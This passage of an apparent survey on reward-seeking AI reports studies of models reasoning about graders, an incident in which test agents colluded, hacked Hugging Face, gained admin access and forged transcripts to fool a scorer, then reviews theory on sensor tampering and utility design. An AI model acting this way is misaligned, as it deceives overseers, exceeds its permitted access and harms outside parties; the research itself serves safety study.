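The older experiment that Turner cites comes closer to testing that. In 2024 Anthropic researchers tried to lead a Claude model gradually toward modifying its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This low rate supports Turner's prediction for that model, but later models have had much more reinforcement learning.

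### Attending to the grader

Models have come to reason more about how people and programs evaluate them. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, OpenAI researchers Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (2026) studied a training run of the company's reasoning model o3 that took place before any safety training. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside a scenario's story. On alignment tests that were not part of the training run, the share of samples in which the model said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests this share stayed at zero, although metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test.

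In one scenario that tests whether a model will falsify logs, metagaming rose steadily while reasoning length stayed about the same, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the increase. The model also searched more often for a grader in its environment.

Over the same period, successful reward hacking in the training environments remained very low, even though the model was attending to the grader. In a scenario about falsifying a survey, it considered more and more possibilities for what might earn reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. These results make it hard to tell from a model's written reasoning whether its thoughts about the grader affect what it does.

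Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this by changing what models believed about the grader. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of synthetic documents, such as fake news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a feature f, such as a compact way of writing loops, while users prefer the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The measure is:

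```
gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and users want the opposite)
    − (rate of f when users want f and the grader wants the opposite)
```

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the conflicting one. The researchers needed two conflicting preferences because, in early trials, a model that learned about one party's preference often inferred that others shared it. A model trying to please its users might therefore follow the grader's preference because it assumes they share it.

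To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. But on the other three test sets, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader over users. They attribute this partly to the original model's existing preference for the grader.

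When the method was applied to four checkpoints (saved copies) from the o3 training run, the gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew during training. Conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and the results were mixed on the other two.

The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to complete its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task completed.

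| o3 checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern. The model attended to the grader in a strong sense, because changing only the grader's supposed preferences changed the model's behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a late checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

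The method can't show that a model values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues say it doesn't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification. A model might also treat the grader's standard as the definition of a correct answer. The evidence about training over time comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. The synthetic documents could also have changed more than the beliefs they targeted.

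Højmark and colleagues also found a link between exploitation and attention to the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models to cheat on coding tests. On a coding-style measure, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The synthetic documents didn't mention the cheats these models had learned, so the training seems to have taught them something more general than particular tricks.

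Højmark and colleagues say that Anthropic's measurements inside its models point the same way. A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward. This suggests the model used the representation to earn reward, but a model could do so whether or not reward was its goal.

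### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a specified vulnerability in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, the flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that no model had solved 198 of the 898.

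OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents went on to take part in the attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood.

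Within hours of setting up a message board, the agents worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They thought submitting those flags would fail because the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI hadn't implemented this check, so the flags would have passed, but the agents spent days looking for ways to fool the check. They attacked Hugging Face to look for information about the scorer, and METR concludes that this motive seemed more important than stealing answers.

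The agents exploited a score and attended closely to the grader. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool results. In the cases METR saw, the reason agents gave for altering transcripts was always to deceive the automated scorer, not humans.

The attempts to alter records and interfere with scoring also resemble the third part of Turner's test, which requires trying to influence the process that assigns reward. But in the incident, the agents didn't face a clear choice between completing a task without reward and getting reward without completing it. About 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. An agent that preferred to solve its task honestly but also wanted to pass would have had the same reason to cheat once it decided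 the task was impossible.

Some of the agents' behavior doesn't fit a simple desire for reward. Agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing but would help others learn about the scorer. Recruiters sometimes targeted agents with little budget left, or told them they had nothing to lose because they had already seen a flag they shouldn't have. METR found that agents joined the attack partly because they were inclined to help their peers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants high reward on its current episode, and argues that several related motivations are at least comparably plausible. An agent that sacrifices its own score so that other agents can pass is closer to having one of those motivations.

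METR's investigation didn't cover how training had produced this behavior, so the only detailed account comes from OpenAI. Its researchers found that the models had earned reward for unintended solutions during training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the original's storage location, copied the library and received a positive reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but its interface couldn't set the time, so it gained administrator access to the machine and changed the time. Cheating and this kind of probing both became more common during training runs that contributed to the models involved.

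OpenAI's examples fit the update rule, since reward for getting around an obstacle makes a model more likely to get around the next one, whether or not it wants reward. The tendency also depended heavily on the setting. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, models' tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product.

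## Utility over the agent's history of actions and observations

A reward maximizer covers its camera because the number it maximizes arrives through a channel that it can influence. Daniel Dewey's alternative, in *Learning What to Value*, is an agent that receives no such number. Its designers instead give it a fixed utility function U, which assigns a number to its whole history of actions and observations. Dewey called this agent an observation-utility maximizer. If it acts for m steps, its formula is the earlier recursion with all the weight on the final step:

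```
v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)
v(h)  = maxₐ v(ha)      if h is shorter than m steps
v(h)  = U(h)            if h is m steps long
```

If U(h) is the sum of the rewards recorded in h, the agent is a reward maximizer. But U can depend on anything in the history, and the designers can leave rewards out altogether.

A reward maximizer deciding whether to cover its camera predicts the reward it would receive and values the plan by that reward, whatever caused it. An observation-utility maximizer predicts the history that would follow and evaluates that history with its current utility function U. It has no reward signal to overwrite, but it could still interfere with its camera, because U depends partly on the camera's output. Whether it would want to rewrite U is a separate problem.

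### Why the agent might leave its sensors alone

Dewey argued that a well-designed observation-utility maximizer has no reason to deceive its own sensors. An agent that tampers with a sensor leaves evidence in its history, such as the action it took and any odd observations that followed. A well-designed U gives little or no weight to the sensor's later readings. The agent applies U when it plans, so it can see in advance that tampering would gain it nothing.

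For the household robot, compare a U that looks only at the image with one that also looks at the action:

| History | Probability, given the action | U from the image alone | U from the action and the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, image of a clean room | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, image of a dirty room | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cover the camera, image of a clean room | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot covers the camera, as the reward maximizer did, if its utility function takes only the image as input. If the function also takes the action as input, covering the camera is worth 0 and the robot cleans.

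Dewey's argument is compatible with the behavior of Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, which uses the delusion box, because that agent's utility depends only on observations, like the U in the third column. The name of Dewey's own agent, the observation-utility maximizer, is a little misleading, since its U covers actions too.

Such a U could take even the delusion box into account, because the agent's history contains every program it has sent to the box. Designers who knew this could define U so that the goal counts as achieved only if all those programs passed the observations through unchanged. Fake images of a clean room would then give the agent no utility, so it would clean the room even though that takes longer.

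In a real house, no action is labeled as tampering. The robot's history records motor commands such as "raise the arm" and "open the gripper", and the same commands might hang a picture on the wall or over the lens, depending on where the robot is standing. U has to distinguish these cases. Designers can help by adding other sensors, for example by giving credit only when the camera shows a clean floor and the robot's bumper has hit nothing. The robot would then have to fool both sensors, and the second trick would also leave evidence. But the agents in this theory search every possible plan, so a single trick that the designers failed to anticipate is enough to defeat these checks. Dewey's argument shows that some utility functions remove the incentive to tamper, but designers still have to find one. Ring and Orseau expected this to take a lot of effort in a world as complex as the real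 one.

### Histories that look the same

The history may not reflect everything that matters to the designers. Suppose the robot can also hire a contractor. Half of all contractors clean the room, and the other half tape a picture of a clean room over the camera. In both cases the robot's history is (hire, image of a clean room). U is a function of the history, so it must assign the same number to both cases, although the room is clean in only one.

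The designers could address this by setting U(h) to the probability that the room is clean given h. If that history gets 0.5, hiring has an expected utility of 0.5, so the robot cleans the room itself, which has an expected utility of 0.9. Averaging U over all the histories an action could lead to gives the overall probability that the room ends up clean. An agent with this U would therefore make the same choices as one whose utility depended directly on whether the room is clean.

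But U has to contain the right probabilities. If the designers believed that 95% of contractors were honest and wrote 0.95, the robot would hire one even if it believed that only 50% were honest. The number in U would stay fixed while the agent's beliefs improved with experience. The designers could let U take account of everything else in the history, including reviews of the contractor that the robot has read. U would then need its own theory of how evidence bears on the state of the room, which would duplicate much of what the agent already has in ρ. Hibbard's proposal to calculate utility from the agent's learned model avoids this duplication.

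Other writers proposed a similar design with the same limit. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, complained that AIXI, given the chance, would hack its input channel to observe good things instead of making good things happen. Mennen describes a variant by a writer called Anja that replaces the sum of rewards with a single utility for the entire sequence of actions and observations. This variant can penalize hacking that shows up in the sequence, but it cannot value differences that don't appear there.

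### Does a history utility express more than reward?

The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. If he is right, a reward maximizer's range of goals is no narrower than that of an agent with a utility function over entire histories, though it may seem much narrower. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which the hypothesis is true.

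They begin with preferences over histories. Since an agent is usually unsure what will happen, they let it compare prospects, meaning probability distributions over histories. They then list five conditions, or axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can rank any two prospects, or else is indifferent between them | Having no view at all on whether a clean house is better than an unbroken vase |
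| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring kitchen to hall, hall to bathroom, and bathroom to kitchen |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better | Limiting the average number of breakages |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any risk of fire, however small, to get a cleaner house |
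| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step first multiplies the difference in value between two futures by a fixed number from 0 to 1 | Counting camera images only while the camera is uncovered |

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that preferences satisfy them exactly when the expected value of some utility function reproduces those preferences. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point, so doubling every utility or adding 5 to each changes no choice. For this reason, *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares reward to a language. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it helps to express.

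A history utility is easy to convert into rewards. Bowling and colleagues define the reward at each step as the change in utility over that step. If a robot's utility is 0 at the start and 0.5, 0.5 and 2 after the first, second and third days, the rewards are 0.5, 0 and 1.5, which add up to the final utility of 2. A sum of rewards can therefore express anything that a history utility can, provided that each reward may depend on the entire history.

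The two agents' incentives can still differ, depending on where the rewards are calculated. If the robot calculates them itself from its own history, it is an observation-utility maximizer described in different terms. If a device in the house calculates them and sends the results to the robot, the robot can get more reward by taking over the device.

An outside source of reward does have an advantage, though, when the designer observes more than the agent does. Bowling and colleagues also consider this case, giving the designer her own stream of observations. A designer standing in the room can tell an honest contractor from a dishonest one and send a different reward in each case. The reward then gives the robot information that its camera doesn't, but through a channel that a reward maximizer has reason to corrupt.

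In practice, reinforcement learning mostly uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step. Remembering the whole history may be too much for a real agent or for the person assigning rewards. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can represent a set of preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms. The utility of a history that begins with the step t and continues with h must then have the form:

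```
u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)
```

Here r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount factor that may vary between steps. The first step can shrink or erase the differences in utility between futures, but it scales them all by the same factor and never reverses them.

This rules out a natural kind of sensor-aware utility. Suppose U counts the days on which the camera is uncovered and shows a clean room, and t is the step in which the robot covers the camera. If the robot then waits, a clean image is worth no more than a dirty one, so γ(t) has to be 0. If it instead takes the cover off the next day, a clean image is worth one day more than a dirty one, as it would be without t, so γ(t) has to be 1, and no single value fits both cases. A Markov reward could stop counting days once the camera is covered, but it could not start counting them again when the robot removes the cover.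 The designers could fix this by adding an item to each observation that reports whether the cover is on, but the robot might then have a reason to falsify that report.

Utility over histories still requires four of the five axioms, including independence, which excludes some goals. For example, suppose the designers want the robot to clean as many rooms as possible while breaking at most one vase a day on average. Each day, plan A cleans one room and breaks one vase, while plan B cleans three rooms and breaks two vases. Plan B exceeds the limit, so A is better. Now suppose the robot flips a coin each day and does nothing on heads. If it follows A on tails, it averages half a room and half a vase. If it follows B on tails, it averages one and a half rooms and one vase, which is within the limit, so B is now better. No utility function over histories can produce this reversal, because the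 coin halves the expected utility of both plans relative to doing nothing, so their order stays the same. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with limits on averages can violate both independence and continuity.

Completeness is also a substantial assumption. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. If a designer thinks that justice and mercy sometimes can't be ranked against each other, even as equals, neither a reward nor a history utility can express her view.

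### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, start from the behavior a designer wants. The designer knows which policies (rules that pick an action in each state) she would accept from a learning agent, and has to find a Markov reward that makes exactly those policies optimal. The authors prove that for some tasks no such reward exists.

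In one example, Alice wants Bob to always move in the same direction on a grid, where the state is Bob's position. If "always north" and "always east" are both optimal under a Markov reward, north and east must both be optimal actions on every square Bob might occupy. Zigzagging between them is then optimal too, which Alice didn't want. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule for this kind of task. A set of policies can be the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward only if each state has a fixed set of approved actions and the set contains exactly the policies that always choose from them.

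A utility function over histories can easily express the grid task by giving 1 to any history in which all the moves match and 0 to the rest. But it can't express every task on these lists. In another example from Abel and colleagues, Alice cares what Bob would do in a state that he never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state produce identical histories, so no history utility can separate them. This is a purer form of the contractor problem, because the world is the same under both policies and no sensor could detect a difference.

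*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* also notes that no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. A utility function over histories can't do this either. A random policy's expected utility is an average of the expected utilities of the deterministic policies it mixes, so at least one of those policies has an expected utility at least as high.

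Tasks that no Markov reward can express are common in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, typically with four states and three actions, and used an algorithm to check whether a Markov reward could express each set. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no such reward. These failures were more frequent when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The exact rates depend on the environments chosen.

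Their most relevant result for universal agents is that a task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. Alice then has to know which environment Bob will be in before she can choose a reward. Hutter preferred reward to a hand-written utility function because designers don't know what environment their agent will face. The same ignorance can also prevent them from fixing a reward function in advance, although a person who gives rewards while watching the agent can adapt to what she sees.

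### Histories that end early

Wyeth and Hutter wanted to remove AIXI's fixed commitment to reward because they think it might lead the agent to seek power. Bowling and colleagues assume finite histories and true probability distributions, but AIXI has neither, so Wyeth and Hutter had to decide what value U should have when a history stops.

The difficulty comes from the programs in the universal prior that fall silent partway through. No algorithm can identify all of them, so designers can't filter them out. As a result, the probabilities that the agent assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1. Suppose it gives 0.5 to observations that lead to a utility of 1 and 0.3 to observations that lead to 0, with 0.2 missing. Its expected utility depends on what the missing 0.2 means:

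- It could be the chance that the agent dies. The designers then have to assign a utility to the shortened history. If that is 0, the expected utility is 0.5, and if it is 1, the expected utility is 0.7.
- It could be a defect in the predictions, which the agent repairs by ignoring the silent programs and rescaling the rest. The expected utility is then 0.5/0.8, or 0.625.
- It could be plain ignorance. Something will happen next, but the agent has no basis for saying what.

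Wyeth and Hutter explore the last reading using the Choquet integral. The agent considers every way of assigning the missing probability to possible futures and evaluates each policy by the one that gives the lowest expected utility. In the example, it assumes that the missing 0.2 leads to a utility of 0, so the expected utility is 0.5. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility.

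Whether the end of a history is read as death or as ignorance can change what the agent does. In the earlier example, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky one gives 2 but may end the history. If the ending counts as death, the safe policy has the higher total, 1 against 2/3. If it counts as ignorance, the history goes on in some unknown way, and because the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst case is a reward of 1 at every later step. The risky policy then gets at least as much as the safe one at every step and sometimes more, for a total of 4/3.

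| Reading of the ending | Rewards of 1 and 2: safe policy | Rewards of 1 and 2: risky policy | Rewards of 0 and 1: safe policy | Rewards of 0 and 1: risky policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, nothing more counts | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Ignorance, worst continuation | 1 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

The last two columns subtract 1 from every reward, which would make no difference if histories never ended. On the death reading, this changes the agent's choice from safe to risky, because a living agent that earns 0 is now no better off than a dead one. Designers who adopt this reading have to choose the zero point of reward carefully, since it determines how much the agent values staying alive. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work in which agents with only negative rewards behave suicidally. On the ignorance reading, subtracting 1 lowers every value by 1 and changes no choice.

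The two readings agree in the last two columns because the lowest possible reward is 0, so the worst continuation is worth the same as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this holds whenever rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward. AIXI's standard value function is then a special case of the Choquet integral. But the death reading also allows utilities that the integral can't reproduce, such as one that ranks an early death above the worst life that could have followed.

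Dewey's agent runs for a fixed number of steps with finitely many actions and observations, so it has finitely many policies and a best one always exists. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy also exists for continuous utility functions when histories can go on forever, whether or not they might also stop.

Their other main result, on computability, favors the ignorance reading. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can produce estimates that never fall and that approach the true value, without necessarily showing how close they are. If U is continuous and both U and the agent's beliefs are lower semicomputable, so is the Choquet value of the best policy. On the death reading, the best policy's value can fail to be lower semicomputable when some rewards are negative.

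The practical gain is small. Earlier methods for approximating AIXI need only a weaker property, so the result doesn't directly improve them, and the agent's beliefs often stop being lower semicomputable when it updates on new observations. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify planning for the worst case. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs and considers the death interpretation insufficiently justified too.

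## Utility over the states of a learned world model

Hibbard's agent is a state-utility agent, so its designers don't have to write a theory of evidence into U. The agent calculates utility by choosing a model of its environment and then evaluating the states inside that model.

### Hibbard's two steps

The agent begins by looking for the single program that best explains its history h. Hibbard lets these programs make random choices, so one program can describe a world in which cleaning works nine times in ten. The agent picks:

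```
q₀ = the program q with the highest P(h | q) · ρ(q)
```

P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in h in response to the actions in h. As in AIXI, the prior weight ρ(q) halves with each extra bit of length. Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 at every step would produce this sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. For a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.5, the figure is 0.125, so the agent prefers the second program if it is even one bit shorter. If 80% of a much longer history is ones, the agent switches to the first.

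The chosen program has internal states that the agent never observes directly, such as whether the room is clean. Let z be a sequence of these states. The agent averages its utility over the sequences that could lie behind its history:

```
u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) · u_q₀(h, z)
```

If utility is 1 when the room is clean and 0 otherwise, u(h) is the model's probability that the room is clean. After the household robot hires a contractor, this probability changes with the reviews it reads, and the designers do not have to specify its value. Covering the camera does not raise u(h), because the model does not treat the resulting image as evidence about the room.

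The agent starts without a model, so Hibbard gives it a separate training objective for its first M steps, which drives it to learn one. Nobody has an algorithm for finding the best program, but the agent can search among programs up to some length or use standard methods for learning models of this type. With either shortcut, a computer can calculate Hibbard's utility.

### Why the agent leaves the delusion box alone

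In one of Hibbard's examples, a variable s is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps, then takes a new random value. The agent observes s and bets on its next value, with a utility of 1 for each correct bet. The agent also has a very small delusion box, a switch that replaces its observation with any value it chooses.

During training, the agent can learn that s is distinct from the observation. If it uses the switch for a step or two and then releases it, the observation goes back to its earlier value. Something other than the observation must have stored that value, so the agent's model needs a separate variable for it.

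An agent that leaves the switch alone bets correctly on three steps out of four and is right half the time on the fourth, for an average of 3.5/4 = 0.875. An agent that always uses the switch can only guess and averages 0.5. If the designers had instead defined utility by the observation, the agent could place a bet and set the observation to match it every time.

| What the bet has to match | Switch off | Switch always on |
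|---|---|---|
| The variable s in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| The agent's own observation | 0.875 | 1 |

In Hibbard's other example, the agent's utility depends on correctly guessing a variable it can't see, which always equals the value a visible variable had one step earlier. The visible variable follows a fixed rule 99% of the time and does the opposite 1% of the time. An agent that keeps watching the visible variable is always right. If it uses its delusion box, its accuracy falls to 99% after one blind step, about 94% after ten and about 66% after a hundred, and continues toward 50%.

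For this second example, Hibbard proves that an agent with the correct model will not use the box. His argument that the agent will learn the correct model is less formal, because a coincidence could mislead the agent. For instance, the 1% exceptions might happen to fall on steps when it took a particular action.

In both cases, the agent avoids delusion because it can act better when its model is more certain, and it needs real observations to stay certain. It therefore avoids delusion only to the extent that it needs information. In the first example, the agent needs to look just once every four steps, and it could use the switch on the other three without losing anything. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model has no further reason to observe anything.

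Hibbard also says that he demonstrates his claim by examples and does not prove it for a broad class of agents. In both examples, the agent's actions have no effect on the variables it is trying to predict, so the examples don't cover agents that have to change the world to get what they want.

### Tampering with the inputs to a reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, analyzes the same problem more generally. It uses diagrams in which arrows show what can causally influence what. An agent can have a reward-based incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward. The diagrams can therefore rule out an incentive but can't establish that one exists, because an arrow only means that influence is possible.

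Apart from tampering with the reward function itself, an agent can tamper with the information that function receives. Everitt and colleagues define this as changing the relationship between the task and the observations beyond the range its designers intended. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, but designers expect that. A self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived and stops driving has gone beyond the range. In an ordinary reinforcement learner, the diagram contains this path:

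```
action → how observations depend on the world → observation → reward
```

Their example is a grid in which an agent should push diamonds into a goal area. It sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. Stepping on a certain tile adds a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens, and the fake then follows the agent around. The agent gets the highest reward by collecting four fake diamonds, which fill its view, and walking to the goal area. (A fifth would clear them all.)

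If the agent and the reward function share observations, fooling the reward function also stops the agent from seeing real diamonds. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can fool that camera and keep its own view clear, so a separate camera strengthens the incentive to fool it.

One remedy is to let the reward depend on the entire history, as Dewey's utility does. If some fixed policy reliably completes the task, designers can reward only histories in which the agent follows that policy. In one version of the grid, this means rewarding the agent only if it steps up, steps right and stops. Everitt and colleagues concede that designers who could write such a reward function might as well program the policy directly. A useful reward function has to reward success however the agent achieves it, which is much harder to specify.

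The other remedy generalizes Hibbard's. The reward function takes as its input the agent's belief state, a summary of what the history implies about the world. Observations then affect reward only by changing what the agent believes. But the agent's model can change, and a new model may encode the same beliefs differently. Suppose the belief state lists the probability that a room is clean, then the probability that it is dirty, and the reward is the first number. An agent that is 90% sure the room is clean has the belief state (0.9, 0.1). If a retrained model lists the probability of a dirty room first, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9), the reward drops to 0.1, and the agent would now get more reward for believing the room is dirty.

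An agent that plans for future changes to its world model may have a reason to keep its current model, even if a new one would predict better. It could also accept the new model and adjust the reward function to match. Everitt and colleagues describe a different agent, which plans as if its future actions will follow its current model. They argue that this agent has no incentive to influence later models if the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

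Even then, belief-based reward prevents input tampering only if two conditions hold. The reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent may seek out belief states that the function misinterprets. The observations must also sometimes reveal whether the agent is making progress on the task. In the grid they do, because the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it. Where some histories are clearer than others, designers can reward only those where success is nearly certain.

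### Goals written before the model exists

In Hibbard's approach, designers have to state the goal before the agent has learned the model that the goal refers to. This isn't a problem for chess, where they can program the model in advance. If they know nothing about the environment, they can't define a model-based utility function. Designers know some things about the physical world but not everything, so Hibbard suggests that they write specifications, such as descriptions and photographs, for the agent to match with parts of its model. For example, they might define utility as 1 when a man named John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent would then need to find the parts of its model that match John Smith and his health.

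The specification may match nothing, or several things. In the example with the hidden variable, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", which works only because there is exactly one such variable. Hibbard expects designers of sophisticated agents to know enough about the world to write specifications that work, and he leaves the matching to existing research on recognizing objects and people. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, are less optimistic, because goals like making people happy are vague and a designer may be unable to interpret the agent's internal representation if it is a neural network.

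A match can also fail later, when the agent replaces its model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. One of his examples is an agent that learns classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects, which would leave its goal without a clear meaning. An agent that maximizes reward avoids the problem because its observations stay the same whatever it believes about them. De Blanc still rejects maximizing reward, since reward is only a proxy for the changes in the world that designers want.

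His solution is to build a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it. The program that searches for φ also searches for a map in the other direction, and it selects for pairs of maps that let each model imitate the other. For example, if the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what an action would do and translates the answer back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

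De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. The best map from ten runs of the search was:

| Old location | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
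| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows which old locations a new location corresponds to. The right end of the new corridor corresponds to the right end of the old one, so the agent gets a utility of 1 there and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

The map works less well for some other goals. If the goal had been to stand in either of the two left-hand locations, the map would give the new middle location a utility of about 0.5, which seems reasonable because half of that location is in the left half. But if the goal had been to stand exactly one step from the left end, the map would also give the middle location about 0.5, although it is two steps away. The map depends only on the structure of the two models, so it can't account for what the designer meant by the goal.

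De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same.

### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a similar difficulty for an AI system trying to help a person. He represents the person as an ideal agent with a model of the world. Most of what she cares about, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, is represented by latent variables, which she infers from her senses but never observes directly. Her values are a function of these variables in her own model.

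A system that tries to satisfy a person's estimates of the things he values can go badly wrong. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. Some of these worlds contain a genocide that he doesn't notice in the pictures. He ranks a world low only when he sees evidence of mass graves, so the system may conclude that he prefers genocides to stay out of the news. The system should therefore aim at the things he values, not at his estimates of them.

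Some of the variables in a person's model of the world may not correspond to anything real. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, there is nothing for the system to improve. Wentworth's pointers problem is to find out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what that correspondence means. A system that uses the person's model may make bad predictions, but a more accurate model may not contain the variables that define the person's values.

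Hibbard leaves this step to a matching algorithm. Even if a system with a good command of English knows what "clean" means, the designers still have to make that meaning what the system maximizes, because a system can understand a request perfectly and still pursue something else.

Wentworth thinks the problem is solvable in at least some cases. The concept of a tree, for instance, picks out a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and learning about one tree helps to predict others. Even an alien with a very different model could recognize that pattern. For cases like the ghosts, Abram Demski, from whom Wentworth took the name of the problem, argues in a comment that no outside rule should settle the matter. People often discover that something they valued isn't real, and he thinks an AI system should treat the translation as part of their values and learn how they would want to deal with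 such discoveries.

### State utilities that reward delusion

Defining utility over states doesn't by itself rule out delusion, because an agent's sensors are also part of the world. Everitt and Hutter split each state into a sensor state and an inner state, which covers everything else. They prove that if utility depends only on the inner state, the value of an action does too. Such an agent gains nothing from manipulating its sensors as an end in itself.

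Their counterexample is a utility function equal to the reward after the sensors have altered it. This is a legitimate function of the state, and an agent that maximizes it will set its sensors to report the highest reward. The household robot could have the same problem if its designers specified the goal as "the camera shows a clean room". The camera is an object in the house, so this goal is about the state of the house, but the robot could achieve it by covering the camera.

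Designers may not be able to separate the sensors from everything else perfectly, but Everitt and Hutter show that small errors in the separation have small effects. For example, if changing only the sensors can never change utility by more than 0.01, then ignoring them changes the value of any action by at most 0.01. Covering the camera would then be worth at most 0.01 to the household robot, and cleaning would be worth at least 0.89. The sensors could affect the choice only between plans whose values, with the sensors ignored, are within 0.02 of each other.

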